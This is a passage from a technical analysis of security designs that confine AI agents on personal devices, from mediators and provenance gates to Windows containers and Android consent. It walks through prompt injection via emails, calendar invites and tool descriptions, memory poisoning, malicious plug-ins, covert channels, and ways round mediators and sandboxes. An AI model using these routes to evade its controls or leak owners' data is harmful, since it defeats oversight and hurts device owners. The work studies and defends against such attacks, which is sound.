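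AARM distrusts the model, the runtime, the agent's memory and everything the agent reads. It trusts the mediator, the policy store, the people who write the policies, the cryptographic keys, and the underlying operating system, network and hardware.

AARM does not specify where the mediator runs, so two compliant products could withstand very different attackers. The mediator can be a gateway between the agent and its tools. Code in the agent's process cannot bypass the gateway if the network forces all tool traffic through it, but shell commands and local file access do not pass through it. The mediator can also be a library inside the agent's runtime, where it can observe much more of what the agent does. An attacker who controls only the model's outputs still has to go through the library, but one who runs code in the process can bypass it.

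### How well Parallax blocked attacks

Of the three designs, only Parallax comes with an evaluation. AgenticOS is a conceptual architecture, and AARM sets requirements for products that others would build and test.

Fokou first tried the attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models refused every attack, with or without Parallax, so these runs gave no evidence about the engine. He then removed the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the engine, as an attacker who controlled the model's outputs could. He also sent 50 legitimate actions to see how many the engine would wrongly block.

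In its default configuration, Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the legitimate actions. In its strictest configuration, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of those 18 errors came from the trained classifier, which had learned to recognise prompt injections in text and misclassified ordinary emails and file contents as attacks. Few owners would tolerate an assistant that failed at a third of its tasks, and Fokou warns that frustrated users may switch such protection off.

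The 98.9% block rate is much less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can repeat whichever attacks work. One of the three successful attacks sent data to a web address that looked like a validation service.

The perfect score in the strictest configuration also calls for some caution. Early tests exposed gaps in the rules, and Fokou added new rules and 17 attack patterns to close them before obtaining the published results. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the score therefore partly measures how well the rules fit these particular attacks. The sample of legitimate actions is small as well. Zero errors in 50 independent trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

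Of the 280 blocked attacks, the fixed rules stopped 43, the patterns and classifier stopped 163, the separate language model stopped 73, and a simulated human stopped one. People can read the fixed rules and work out exactly what they forbid, but for attacks that reached the classifier or the language model, Parallax relied on another model's judgement instead of the agent's. The checking model is harder to manipulate because it sees so little, but Fokou notes that this also makes it worse at judging ambiguous actions.

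Fokou describes a gap that the test results don't capture. A hijacked agent can write a script to disk and then run it. The engine checks the file write and the command that runs the script, but the script's own actions do not pass through the engine. In Anderson's terms, the mediator is not always invoked.

The tests also provide little evidence about an attacker who runs code inside the agent's process. Parallax has the agent process attempt several forbidden actions at start-up, such as writing a file to the host computer, and refuses to start if any of them succeeds. This check catches a badly configured sandbox, but not an attacker who later escapes a correctly configured one.

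### Misuse within the assistant's authority

Suppose an attacker has complete control of the assistant, but the mediator on the payment phone correctly enforces a cap of 50 euros a day. The assistant can still send the attacker 50 euros every day, or 1,500 euros over 30 days. The guarantee holds because each day's total stays within the cap.

This is a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. The mediator cannot solve it by checking the assistant's permissions, because the assistant is allowed to make the payment. Fokou's guarantee for Parallax excludes a related case, in which an agent uses up resources through many actions that are each legitimate.

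AARM tries to catch some misuse by measuring how far each action has drifted from the user's original request. In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client, reads the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, researches the competitor and then opens confidential strategy documents. No attacker is involved, and every step has a plausible justification. A mediator that measures drift might stop the agent before it reaches the documents, but the measure relies on a learned estimate of how similar two pieces of text are. If the designers promise that the assistant will stick to its task, that estimate becomes part of the trusted computing base.

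Reducing the assistant's authority is usually more dependable. The owner could let it pay only a landlord and an electricity company without approval. A hijacked assistant could then overpay the landlord, but it could not send money to a stranger. This is less convenient, because the owner would have to approve every payment to a new plumber.

Designers can also make misuse easier to undo. Parallax saves a copy of a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it, so the owner can restore the file. It cannot recall an email or reverse a bank transfer. The owner will see the transfer on a bank statement, but the theft of information may leave no trace.

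### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) distinguishes two ways that somebody else's program can harm a customer who runs it on private data, even if the program cannot reach anything it shouldn't. It can do its job badly, which leaves the customer with bad results as evidence, or it can leak the data to the program's owner, usually without any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

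Blocking the obvious routes, such as files and messages, is not enough to stop leaks. In one of Lampson's examples, the program sends its owner a bill, which the owner needs to see, and hides information in the amount. A program can also use a covert channel, a route not intended for communication. For example, it can vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown.

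The same thing can happen on the payment phone. Suppose the assistant can read a file containing a 256-bit encryption key, and the mediator stops it from sending the file or any text taken from it. The assistant is still allowed to send meeting invitations that contain only a time, chosen from the 16 half-hour slots from 9:00 to 16:30. The attacker and the hijacked assistant agree on a code in which 9:00 stands for 0000, 9:30 for 0001, and so on up to 1111 for 16:30. Each invitation then carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 64 invitations carry the whole 256-bit key. Each invitation complies with the policy, so a mediator that checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

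Lampson's solution, which he called masking, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into the channel. On a phone, a trusted calendar program could always offer the first free slot, so that the assistant cannot choose the time. If that is too restrictive, Lampson suggested instead limiting how much information the channel can carry.

Such a limit can be useful if the secret changes often enough. Suppose the mediator allows two invitations a day and the owner replaces the 256-bit key every 30 days. With 16 possible times, 60 invitations reveal 240 bits. The attacker then has only 16 bits to guess, or 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try almost instantly. With two possible times, the invitations reveal 60 bits. The assistant can also signal by not sending an invitation, and this third option raises the total to about 95 bits. That leaves about 161 bits, far too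 many to guess.

These figures cover only the channels the designers have noticed. If the assistant could also choose among eight standard greetings, each invitation would carry another three bits, and 37 invitations would be enough for the whole key. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Few agent designs claim to limit these leaks. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a mediator for outgoing messages that gives each destination a budget of hidden bits. Metere measures how much information still gets through in tests and acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Zhao and colleagues propose that AgenticOS send requests at fixed intervals, pad messages to standard sizes and restrict them to templates.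 They aim to make covert channels slow and easier to monitor, not to eliminate them, and they give no measurements. AARM offers only partial protection against leaks through logs, error messages and similar side routes. Fokou's Parallax labels sensitive data and blocks attempts to send labelled data out, but Fokou does not claim to limit what an agent can encode in its choice among permitted actions.

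Even a tight limit on how much the assistant can leak may not protect the owner from harm, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. An encryption key is safe while most of its bits remain secret, but a single bit can reveal whether somebody has a particular diagnosis. A capable agent can work out which fact would do the most damage and use the remaining capacity to send it. A budget of 95 bits a month could therefore protect the owner's encryption key but not their medical records. The safest course is to keep those records where the assistant cannot read them.

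## When a plug-in or automation service is compromised

A hijacked assistant misuses authority that the owner gave to one program. Plug-ins and automation services add other parties, each of which can do harm independently. On the payment phone, someone the owner has never met wrote the calendar plug-in, and another company may own the service that starts the morning task. If the designers treat all of these as part of "the assistant", they can't say what the owner loses when only one party turns hostile.

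### Why plug-ins are separate parties

Many plug-ins reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server offers tools. The agent's software shows their descriptions to the model and runs the calls the model selects. Anyone can publish a server in the public registry. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026 and notes that the code behind a registry name runs with the user's credentials, network position and files.

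Confirmed malicious plug-ins seem to be uncommon. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630, and attributed just over half of those to a single actor. But a plug-in can also become malicious without its author's involvement. *Threat Model*, a document on the risks of agent extensions, lists intruders who take over an honest maintainer's update channel or break into the registry. It also lists publishers who imitate legitimate extensions, the only one of these threats that checking the author's reputation helps against.

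Plug-ins also change after the owner installs them. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one and found that 51% had changed what they advertised. Many of these changes may be harmless rewording, but 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. The registry does not record tool definitions, so a change in what a tool does would not appear there. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later.

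A review covers at most one version of a plug-in. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR built a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. Owners can "pin" a plug-in, which tells the agent to accept only one exact version. However, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four major coding agents that let an attacker replace a trusted plug-in with a malicious one despite the pin.

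These parties also differ in the credentials they hold and when they run. The calendar plug-in may have its own login to the owner's calendar account, which keeps working after the assistant is switched off. An automation service controls when the assistant starts and what it is told to do. If the mediator treats the seven o'clock request as though the owner had typed it, whoever controls the automation service can make requests with the owner's permissions. The mediator needs to record the service as the source of the request and give it narrower permissions.

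### Hostile text, hostile code and misused data

A plug-in written in good faith can still return hostile text. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of an agent connected to a customer support system, where tickets contain whatever customers wrote. A malicious plug-in author can also put instructions in a tool's description. In an attack described in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the description instructs the model to call the tool after every other tool and pass it their outputs for a "security check". This gives the tool data from other plug-ins that it has no permission to read.

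At worst, hostile text gives the attacker control of the model's outputs. The spending cap and the kernel's separation between programs still hold, but guarantees that depend on the model's judgement do not.

If a plug-in runs hostile code on the phone, the mediator's checks on calls to it no longer limit what it does. What the owner can still rely on depends on where the code runs:

- In a sandbox of its own, it can misuse only the calendar and whatever else the sandbox exposes.
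- In the agent's process, it can also take everything held there. The cap survives only if the mediator and the bank credentials are outside that process.
- With the owner's full account rights, it may be able to pay through a logged-in browser, which leaves only the bank's own daily limit.

A remotely hosted plug-in can misuse data without breaking anything on the phone. The assistant sends it the calendar at the owner's request, and the plug-in's operator then sells or loses the data. Such losses are common enough to plan for. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analysed 10,655 MCP servers and found privacy-leakage risks in 12.4% of them, and *MCPHunt* (2026) recounts how a flaw in the work-management company Asana's MCP server exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations. The spending cap and the phone's software are unaffected, but nothing on the phone can recall the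 data. The designers can only limit what the plug-in receives, for instance by sending it the hours when the owner is busy without the appointment names.

A remote operator can also replace the service after a reviewer has approved it. This problem predates today's agents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found developers could change the software behind a skill after approval.

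### AgentKernel and plug-ins that exceed their permissions

A plug-in usually comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. The manifest restricts the plug-in only if something enforces it. The extension system described in *Threat Model* checks permissions only at installation, so a skill whose manifest rules out shell commands can still run them afterwards.

*AgentKernel* includes malicious plug-ins and tools in its threat model. An attacker may publish a plug-in that declares "deceptively narrow permissions" and hides malicious functions, or supply a tool that takes harmless-looking inputs but then starts other programs, reads undeclared files or opens network connections. The attacker may also plant instructions in anything the agent reads, poison its memory, and impersonate another agent with stolen or replayed credentials. The threat model also covers a well-meaning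 operator who sets the permissions too loosely.

Suppose the calendar plug-in's manifest asks for the calendar file and no network access. Before the plug-in starts, AgentKernel lists the files and network addresses that both the manifest and the agent's own permissions allow. It installs this list in the operating system's kernel through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checking programs inside the kernel. The list also applies to any programs the plug-in starts. If the plug-in tries to open a network connection, AgentKernel pauses it, so the false manifest gives the plug-in no extra access.

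A truthful manifest can be more dangerous than a false one. If it lists both calendar and network access, and the owner approves them, the plug-in can send calendar data over the network without exceeding its permissions.

AgentKernel's guarantees rest on five conditions, and breaking any one voids the guarantees that depend on it:

- The attacker cannot forge digital signatures or break other standard cryptography.
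- The attacker cannot extract private keys from AgentKernel's trusted component on the device.
- The agent has no route to models, tools or storage except the three interfaces that AgentKernel controls.
- The attacker cannot alter the eBPF checks without kernel-level privileges, and the kernel enforces them correctly.
- Nobody has compromised the signing key of the central registry that issues agents' identities.

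On a personal device, I would worry most about the third condition. An agent that keeps one old password, or direct access to one folder, can bypass the interfaces, and *AgentKernel* leaves preventing this to whoever deploys the system. The fourth condition is also a problem for many laptops, because eBPF has limited availability on macOS and Windows, and designers would have to find an equivalent there.

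The trusted computing base is also larger than the formal list, which contains the registry, the local component, the three interfaces, eBPF and the cryptography. A later discussion of limitations adds two language-model classifiers, which help decide what content reaches the agent and which actions go ahead. The design has no machine-checked proofs and no measurements of how it performs under attack, so for now it is best read as a precise statement of the requirements such a system would have to meet.

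### Influences that outlast the conversation

Agents on personal devices usually store information, which can carry an attacker's influence into later conversations. An agent with no memory retains nothing from a malicious email after the conversation ends.

Suppose a stranger emails the owner of the payment phone to say that the plumber has changed banks. The assistant summarises the message and saves a note with the new account number. Three weeks later, the owner asks it to pay the plumber 40 euros. The assistant finds the note, which looks like any other stored fact, and pays the stranger. The mediator allows the payment because it is below the cap. Deleting the email after the assistant had saved the note would not have prevented this.

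A scheduled task can preserve an influence even more directly, because it stores both an action and the time or event that triggers it. The owner may approve the task once and never look at it again. Skills and configuration files can persist in the same way. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes a case in which using a skill once made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

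The threat model's adversary class has to include anyone who could have written to the agent's memory, skills, files or schedule in the past, even if they no longer have access. Removing a plug-in doesn't restore the guarantee unless somebody finds and removes everything it left behind.

### The "untrusted-but-admitted" attacker

Maloyan and Namiot (2026) built the threat model in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* around such delayed attacks. Their attacker is "untrusted-but-admitted", meaning someone the owner does not personally trust but whose content reaches the agent through a channel the owner switched on. This could be the sender of an email, a member of a group chat, the author of a web page or the publisher of a plug-in. The attacker has no physical access, no administrator rights on the machine and no help from the model's provider, and cannot bypass the procedure that pairs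 the owner's private messages with the agent.

What this attacker can achieve depends on the agent's settings, so Maloyan and Namiot define three profiles for OpenClaw:

| Profile | What the owner has enabled |
|---|---|
| P0 | Messaging only, with skills, shell commands and file access off |
| P1, the baseline | Memory, skills in the agent's workspace and access to the host machine, with a confirmation the first time each tool runs |
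| P2 | Everything in P1, plus scheduled tasks, outbound network access, third-party skills and a workspace that sandboxed sessions can write to |

One of their scenarios, in which a poisoned memory later causes the agent to email private data to an outsider, needs only P1. In their main scenario, which needs P2, an attacker emails a tip that describes a daily "health check" and includes a web address, and the agent saves the tip to memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a task that reports to the attacker's address. The request came from the owner, who could not see where the address came from. The payment phone has a morning task and third-party plug-ins, so it is closer to P2 than to the baseline.

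Maloyan and Namiot's defence attaches a source label to everything the agent reads or stores. When the model proposes an action with outside effects, a gate outside the model collects the labels of everything that could have influenced the action. The gate allows the action only if the owner trusts every source or has given a one-time approval for that exact action. In the health-check scenario, the saved note carries the label of the email's sender, so the gate blocks the creation of the task.

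They argue that the gate is sound if seven conditions hold. Every read and write must pass through one of ten checkpoints, the labels must come from authenticated sources, and the system must be able to list everything that influenced an action. Approvals must arrive over a separate, hardware-backed channel that the model cannot write to, carry unforgeable signatures, and work only once. Finally, the cryptographic fingerprints that identify each action must be reliable.

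These rules could make the assistant tiresome to use. The gate treats everything that has entered the model's context during the session as a possible influence. Once the assistant has read one stranger's email, every payment, message or new scheduled task for the rest of the session needs the owner's approval. Maloyan and Namiot plan to measure this burden but have not yet done so.

Their evidence about attacks is also preliminary. They gave a model the saved note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content, and in 19 of 20 trials it produced a valid scheduled task that reported to the attacker's address. A two-stage version succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. These results show that the warning alone doesn't prevent the attack, but the trials covered only one scenario and one unnamed model.

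The defence passes 42 software tests, but thirteen of them only check that particular lines exist in OpenClaw's source code. The working adapter covers five of the ten checkpoints and was tested with stand-ins for parts of the real program. Maloyan and Namiot have published a plan for a full evaluation with at least 200 runs per condition. Until they carry it out, nobody knows how well the gate withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

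### Permissions that combine

Every defence so far has judged one plug-in or one action at a time. Suppose the payment phone has two honest plug-ins. One can read the calendar but cannot send anything, and the other can send invitations but cannot read the calendar. Each comes with a true guarantee that it will never disclose the owner's appointments.

A stranger then sends an email with hidden instructions. The assistant asks the first plug-in for this week's appointments, which include a visit to a cancer clinic. It copies them into the description of a new event and has the second plug-in invite the stranger. The appointments have left the phone even though both plug-ins stayed within their permissions. The description field carries the whole week in plain text, so the message doesn't have to be hidden in a permitted choice, as it was by Lampson's leaking program.

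Google's Gemini had a very similar flaw. An attacker could send a calendar invitation containing instructions that Gemini followed only when the user asked about their schedule (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings in a new event, which the attacker could see in some company configurations. Google confirmed the problem and added mitigations, according to CyberInsider.

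Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, shows in general that two sets of abilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. Suppose one plug-in can read the calendar and another can send invitations, and that anyone with both abilities can disclose appointments, which the owner forbids. Neither plug-in can disclose them alone, so inspecting each one separately cannot reveal the problem. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical phenomenon is old and that security researchers have studied it for decades.

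Removing abilities from a safe set leaves it safe, so the intersection of two safe sets is always safe. AgentKernel uses this fact when several skills form one workflow, giving the workflow only the permissions they all share. But for the two calendar plug-ins, {*r*} ∩ {*s*} is empty, so the workflow could do nothing, not even send invitations the owner wants. If the assistant instead called the plug-ins separately, each with its own permissions, it could still carry the text from one to the other.

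*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such pairs are. It examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 ClawHub skills that had each passed an individual check. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of the pairs for combinations such as reading files and sending data over the network. A person then audited a sample of 200 flagged combinations and found that about 18%, after weighting, were real risks. This suggests that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. At that rate, ten of these skills picked at random would form 45 pairs, of which almost two would be risky on average.

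These pairs make harm possible but are not attacks in themselves. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, varying only the installed skills. The models complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials. Whether a model acts on a harmful request depends mainly on the model. This does not strengthen a guarantee that assumes a hijacked assistant, because under that assumption the attacker already has the model's cooperation.

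### From one plug-in to all of them

The mediator enforces limits on amounts by keeping a single total for the whole phone. If each of four plug-ins had its own allowance of 50 unapproved euros a day, the user could lose 200 euros a day even though every plug-in stayed within its limit.

Secrets need a different property. "This plug-in does not disclose the calendar" has to become "calendar entries do not reach anyone the owner has not approved", whichever programs are involved. To check this, the designers need the combined permissions of everything that can act:

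U = A₀ ∪ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

Here A₀ is the set of the assistant's own permissions, and A₁ to Aₙ are those of the plug-ins and automation services. The designers also need a list of the smallest forbidden combinations, such as {*r*, *s*}. The phone passes if U contains none of them. Ten plug-ins can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, but the designers only have to check U, because every group is safe if U is. Checking only pairs could miss a leak that needs three plug-ins, for example if one reads the calendar, another turns it into a web page and a third publishes the page.

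The result holds only until U changes. The phone has to repeat the check whenever the owner installs a plug-in, an update requests more permissions, or somebody adds a forbidden combination to the list. It also has to count abilities that remain in scheduled tasks after the owner removes the plug-in that created them.

The payment phone would fail this check because its assistant reads private mail, so adding any plug-in that can send messages completes a forbidden combination. An assistant that could never do both would be of little use, so the designers need a rule about where data may go. The mediator could label everything that comes from the calendar and refuse to put labelled text into an invitation to an outsider without the owner's approval. Because the model can rephrase labelled text, Maloyan and Namiot propose giving anything it writes the labels of everything it has read. The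 labels must also stay attached when data is stored in memory or scheduled tasks.

With these additions, the designers could promise that no combination of installed plug-ins will put calendar text into a message to an unapproved recipient, even if the assistant is hijacked. The promise depends on all outgoing data passing through the mediator and on the labels being complete. It doesn't cover what a remote plug-in does with appointments it was allowed to receive, or the few bits of information a hijacked assistant can still leak through its choice of meeting time.

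## What the operating system promises to enforce

A mediator is only useful if other programs cannot alter it, steal its bank credentials or bypass it to send data. In the payment example, we have assumed so far that the kernel prevents all three. The safety of that assumption depends partly on the operating system's maker, which may decline to fix flaws in a separation it never promised to defend.

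### Microsoft's list of boundaries

Under its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for a reported flaw, "where commercially reasonable", if the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. It usually considers other flaws only for a future version of Windows.

The criteria name ten boundaries. These six matter most for an agent on a laptop:

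| Boundary | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Kernel | A program without administrator rights reading or changing the kernel |
| Process | An unauthorised program reading or changing another program's code and data |
| AppContainer | A sandboxed program reaching anything outside the sandbox that its permissions do not cover |
| User | One user reading or changing another user's data without authorisation |
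| Session | One logon session interfering with another without authorisation |
| Virtual machine | One virtual machine reading or changing another's code and data |

The word "unauthorised" limits this promise, because Windows by default lets a program open and modify other programs that run in the same account with the same rights. If the assistant and the mediator both run as ordinary programs in the owner's account, a hijacked assistant can rewrite the mediator without crossing a security boundary, and Microsoft would have no flaw to fix. To prevent this, the designers have to run the two programs in different accounts or confine the assistant to a sandbox.

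Microsoft also says that nothing counts as a boundary unless the criteria name it as one, and it lists components that people often mistake for boundaries. One example is Windows Server Containers, which share a single kernel. Microsoft advises anyone who needs to separate mutually hostile customers to instead use containers isolated by Hyper-V, its virtual machine software.

Defence-in-depth features make attacks harder but do not reliably stop them, and Microsoft does not promise to fix ways around them. One such feature randomises memory addresses, which makes many bugs harder to exploit. Another, Controlled Folder Access, is meant to protect chosen folders from malicious apps. An owner might reasonably rely on it to protect tax records, but if somebody found a way past it, Microsoft would not by default issue a fix.

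Microsoft reasons that bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a real boundary or another technique, such as social engineering, to get a foothold on the device. This reasoning is weaker for a device with an agent. Prompt injection requires no software flaw or deception of the owner, and it can give an attacker a foothold in the agent, which already runs on the device and has access to some of the owner's files.

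Under the criteria, Microsoft also does not promise to repair a feature that depends on separations outside its repair promise. This excludes Shielded Virtual Machines, which are meant to protect a virtual machine's secrets from malicious administrators of the host computer. Designers of an agent can apply the same rule. If the mediator's safety depends on a defence-in-depth feature, they should not claim that the 50-euro limit is protected by a boundary Microsoft promises to repair.

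### Administrator rights

Windows administrators can switch off security features, uninstall security updates and change machine-wide settings. Microsoft therefore counts administrators and their programs as part of the trusted computing base and says that the separation between an administrator and the ordinary Windows kernel is not a security boundary. An administrator's program that gets into the kernel gains little that it could not get by other means.

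An agent with administrator rights is therefore also part of the trusted computing base, and so is anyone who hijacks it. If the payment assistant had these rights on a Windows laptop, a malicious email could get it to switch off the mediator. The designers would then have to assume that the model never follows hidden instructions, which is the assumption they added the mediator to avoid.

An agent can also come close to having these rights without anyone deliberately granting them. On many home computers, the owner's everyday account is an administrator account. Windows runs most programs in it with reduced rights and shows a User Account Control prompt when one asks for more. But Microsoft classes User Account Control as a defence-in-depth feature, so it does not promise to fix ways around the prompt. An agent in a separate account without administrator rights is much better contained,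 because an attacker has to break the user or kernel boundary to get out.

Windows also has a smaller Secure Kernel, which the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, keeps apart from the ordinary kernel. Microsoft's exclusion of administrators from the kernel boundary applies only to the ordinary kernel. In October 2024, Microsoft added protected areas called enclaves to its list of security boundaries. Code outside an enclave should be unable to read or change what is inside unless the enclave shares it, although the Secure Kernel always has access.

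The designers could move the bank credentials and the day's running total into an enclave, so that taking over the ordinary kernel would no longer expose them directly. They would still have to stop an attacker from restoring an old copy of the total or changing the date, and the owner's approvals would still reach the enclave through the ordinary parts of Windows. An enclave therefore reduces how much the designers have to trust, but it doesn't secure the payment limit by itself.

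### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

Windows traditionally runs a program with the rights of the person who started it. Microsoft's experimental agent features instead give each agent its own standard account, without administrator rights. The agent works in an "agent workspace", which in the first preview is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Microsoft chose a session because it uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine for common tasks. The features are off by default, and once an administrator turns them on, they apply to everyone who uses the computer.

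The workspace relies on the user and session boundaries, which Microsoft says it will defend according to its servicing criteria. A hijacked assistant that read the owner's saved browser passwords, which the owner never shared with it, would violate the user boundary, and Microsoft would intend to fix the flaw if it was severe enough. If the assistant instead read a tax return in a folder the owner had shared with it, Windows would be working as designed.

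An agent in the workspace can get permission to read and write files in the owner's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, which hold a lot of private material. In the first preview, turning on the features was enough to make these folders available. According to Microsoft, preview builds from December 2025 let the owner choose whether each agent always has access, must ask every time or never has access. The agent can also use apps installed for all users and open any folder that every account on the computer can access.

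Microsoft's warning that planted text can lead to data theft or malware installation therefore still applies inside the workspace. An agent with access to Documents and the internet can send the owner's tax return to a stranger without crossing the workspace's boundary. It can also download malware and run it under the agent's account. The workspace limits the damage because the malware starts with only the agent's rights. To reach the owner's other files or the mediator, the attacker would need a flaw in Windows or help from a program outside the workspace.

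Microsoft's design principles describe its aims, and some go further than its promises to repair flaws. The servicing criteria are the better guide to what it will fix. One principle on Microsoft's support page is that administrators should have no special access to an agent that acts for someone else. But the servicing criteria include administrators in the trusted computing base, so an owner should not rely on this principle against a hostile administrator. Microsoft also aims for users to approve every query for their data and every action, yet the settings let an owner allow access to the six folders permanently.

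### Microsoft Execution Containers

The agent workspace began as a feature for agents that use a computer's apps and files. Microsoft has since released a more general tool, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which developers can use to confine an agent, its plug-ins or the code it writes. Microsoft previewed MXC in June 2026 and made it generally available on 7 October.

A developer or an organisation's administrator writes a policy listing the files and network destinations that a program may use, and MXC runs the program in a container that enforces the policy. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's October announcement, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the website's code but may only read the server's configuration. The container should block any attempt to change the configuration, even if the model concludes that this is the fastest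 way to finish the job. The program cannot change the policy to grant itself more access.

MXC can use several kinds of container. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process isolation as a lightweight form of containment within the user's own environment, suited to running code that a model has just written. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent uses it this way. Session isolation gives the agent a different user account and separates it from the owner's desktop, clipboard and input devices, which makes it harder for the agent to imitate another program's windows or type into them. The first version supported only sessions without an interactive desktop.

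Microsoft also planned micro-VMs, small virtual machines that start quickly, because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. A program in a virtual machine has its own kernel, so taking over that kernel does not immediately let it control the laptop's. Micro-VMs are the strongest of these options for running untrusted code, but they were still experimental in October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

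#### What the containers trust

MXC relies on the operating system to enforce the container's limits, on whoever wrote the policy, and on the program that starts the container. If a developer confines only the code that the model writes, the agent's runtime stays outside the container with whatever rights it already had. An attacker who takes over the runtime can start the next program with a looser policy or without a container. Confining the whole agent supports a much stronger claim, because the policy is beyond the attacker's control only if the attacker is inside the container.

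Most owners of personal laptops will not write these policies themselves and usually have to rely on the app's developer to choose sensible limits. For organisations, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company plans to let them manage MXC "soon" through Intune, its service for administering devices.

Containers also have little control over what happens on other computers. CodeReport Global points out that a sandbox can stop a program from reaching a server, but cannot control what the program's account may do there. If the payment assistant's container held the bank credentials and could connect to the bank, its network rules would not distinguish a payment of 5 euros from one of 500. The designers would still need the mediator, and would use the container to block the assistant's direct route to the bank.

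#### Is an execution container a security boundary?

During the preview, Microsoft warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary and said that some of the policies its software generated were too permissive. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's published notes on the project, the company removed this warning on 6 October 2026, the day before the stable release, without changing any container type. The notes advise readers to keep treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents.

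That advice may be too pessimistic for Windows, where the standard MXC container uses AppContainer. Microsoft lists AppContainer as a security boundary and has said it intends to fix flaws that let a program break out of one.

However, the AppContainer boundary covers only what the container's permissions withhold. Suppose a developer's policy forbids access to the Pictures folder, but a bug in MXC produces a container whose permissions include it. A hostile program could then read the pictures without escaping the container. The October 2024 revision of the servicing criteria predates MXC and does not name it, so the criteria clearly cover the sandbox but make no clear promise about the software that translates policies into sandbox permissions. Testers should therefore check what a contained program can actually reach, as well as what its policy allows.

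The same policy can also have different effects on different computers. On macOS, MXC uses Apple's existing Seatbelt sandbox. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that this version cannot allow or block connections by destination name, so a developer who wants to permit only the calendar company's server has to send the traffic through a separate filtering program, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base. A security claim for an agent that uses MXC should specify the operating system and the type of container.

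### Android's rule of consent

Android has trusted apps less from the start. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain in their description of Android's security model that the system does not assume an app is fully authorised to act for the user. It gives each app its own user identity in the kernel, so the kernel separates two apps much as it would separate two people sharing a computer. Windows agent accounts apply a similar idea to agents.

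Mayrhofer and colleagues also set out a consent rule under which the user, the app's developer and Android itself must all agree to an action. When a map app reads the phone's location, its developer has declared that the app needs this access, the user has granted it, and Android has checked that its own rules allow it. Because the developer can also refuse, a user normally cannot make one app hand over its private files to another if the first app's developer provides no way to do so.

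The rule applies to actions by software that is working properly. The attackers on Mayrhofer and colleagues' list do not follow it, and an agent gives them new openings. Hostile content can now succeed without exploiting a software bug, and attacks through physical access, networks and apps can also make use of the agent.

**Physical access.** An attacker may handle the phone or attack it by radio from nearby. An agent makes an unlocked phone more useful to an attacker who picks it up. An abusive partner, for example, could ask it to summarise a year of messages instead of scrolling through them. An assistant scheduled to read mail at seven in the morning needs access to decrypted mail even if the phone is locked, so the designers cannot keep all of the owner's data encrypted whenever the screen is locked.

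An attacker on the network may listen to the phone's traffic or change it on the way. Encryption protects messages between the assistant and the model's provider from someone who runs a café's wireless network, but not from the provider.

A malicious app may misuse functions that Android or other apps offer, exploit bugs in the system, or imitate another app's screen to collect a password. It may also read what other apps display, or inject taps and typing into them.

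### When an agent operates the screen

A screen-automation agent works by reading other apps' screens and injecting input, both of which are on Android's list of threats. To operate another app's screen, Google's preinstalled assistant needs authority that Android's designers try to keep from malicious apps.

Android can let an agent operate other apps without contradiction, because it already lets accessibility services read the screen aloud for blind users and press buttons for people who cannot use a touchscreen. The threat with those services is that an app might gain these powers without proper consent. With an agent, the owner can give proper consent and the result can still be harmful. An owner may allow the agent to operate a shopping app to buy ingredients for dinner. If a recipe containing malicious instructions then hijacks the agent, the attacker can use that permission to order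 something else. Android can check that the owner gave the agent access to the app, but it cannot check which taps the owner wanted.

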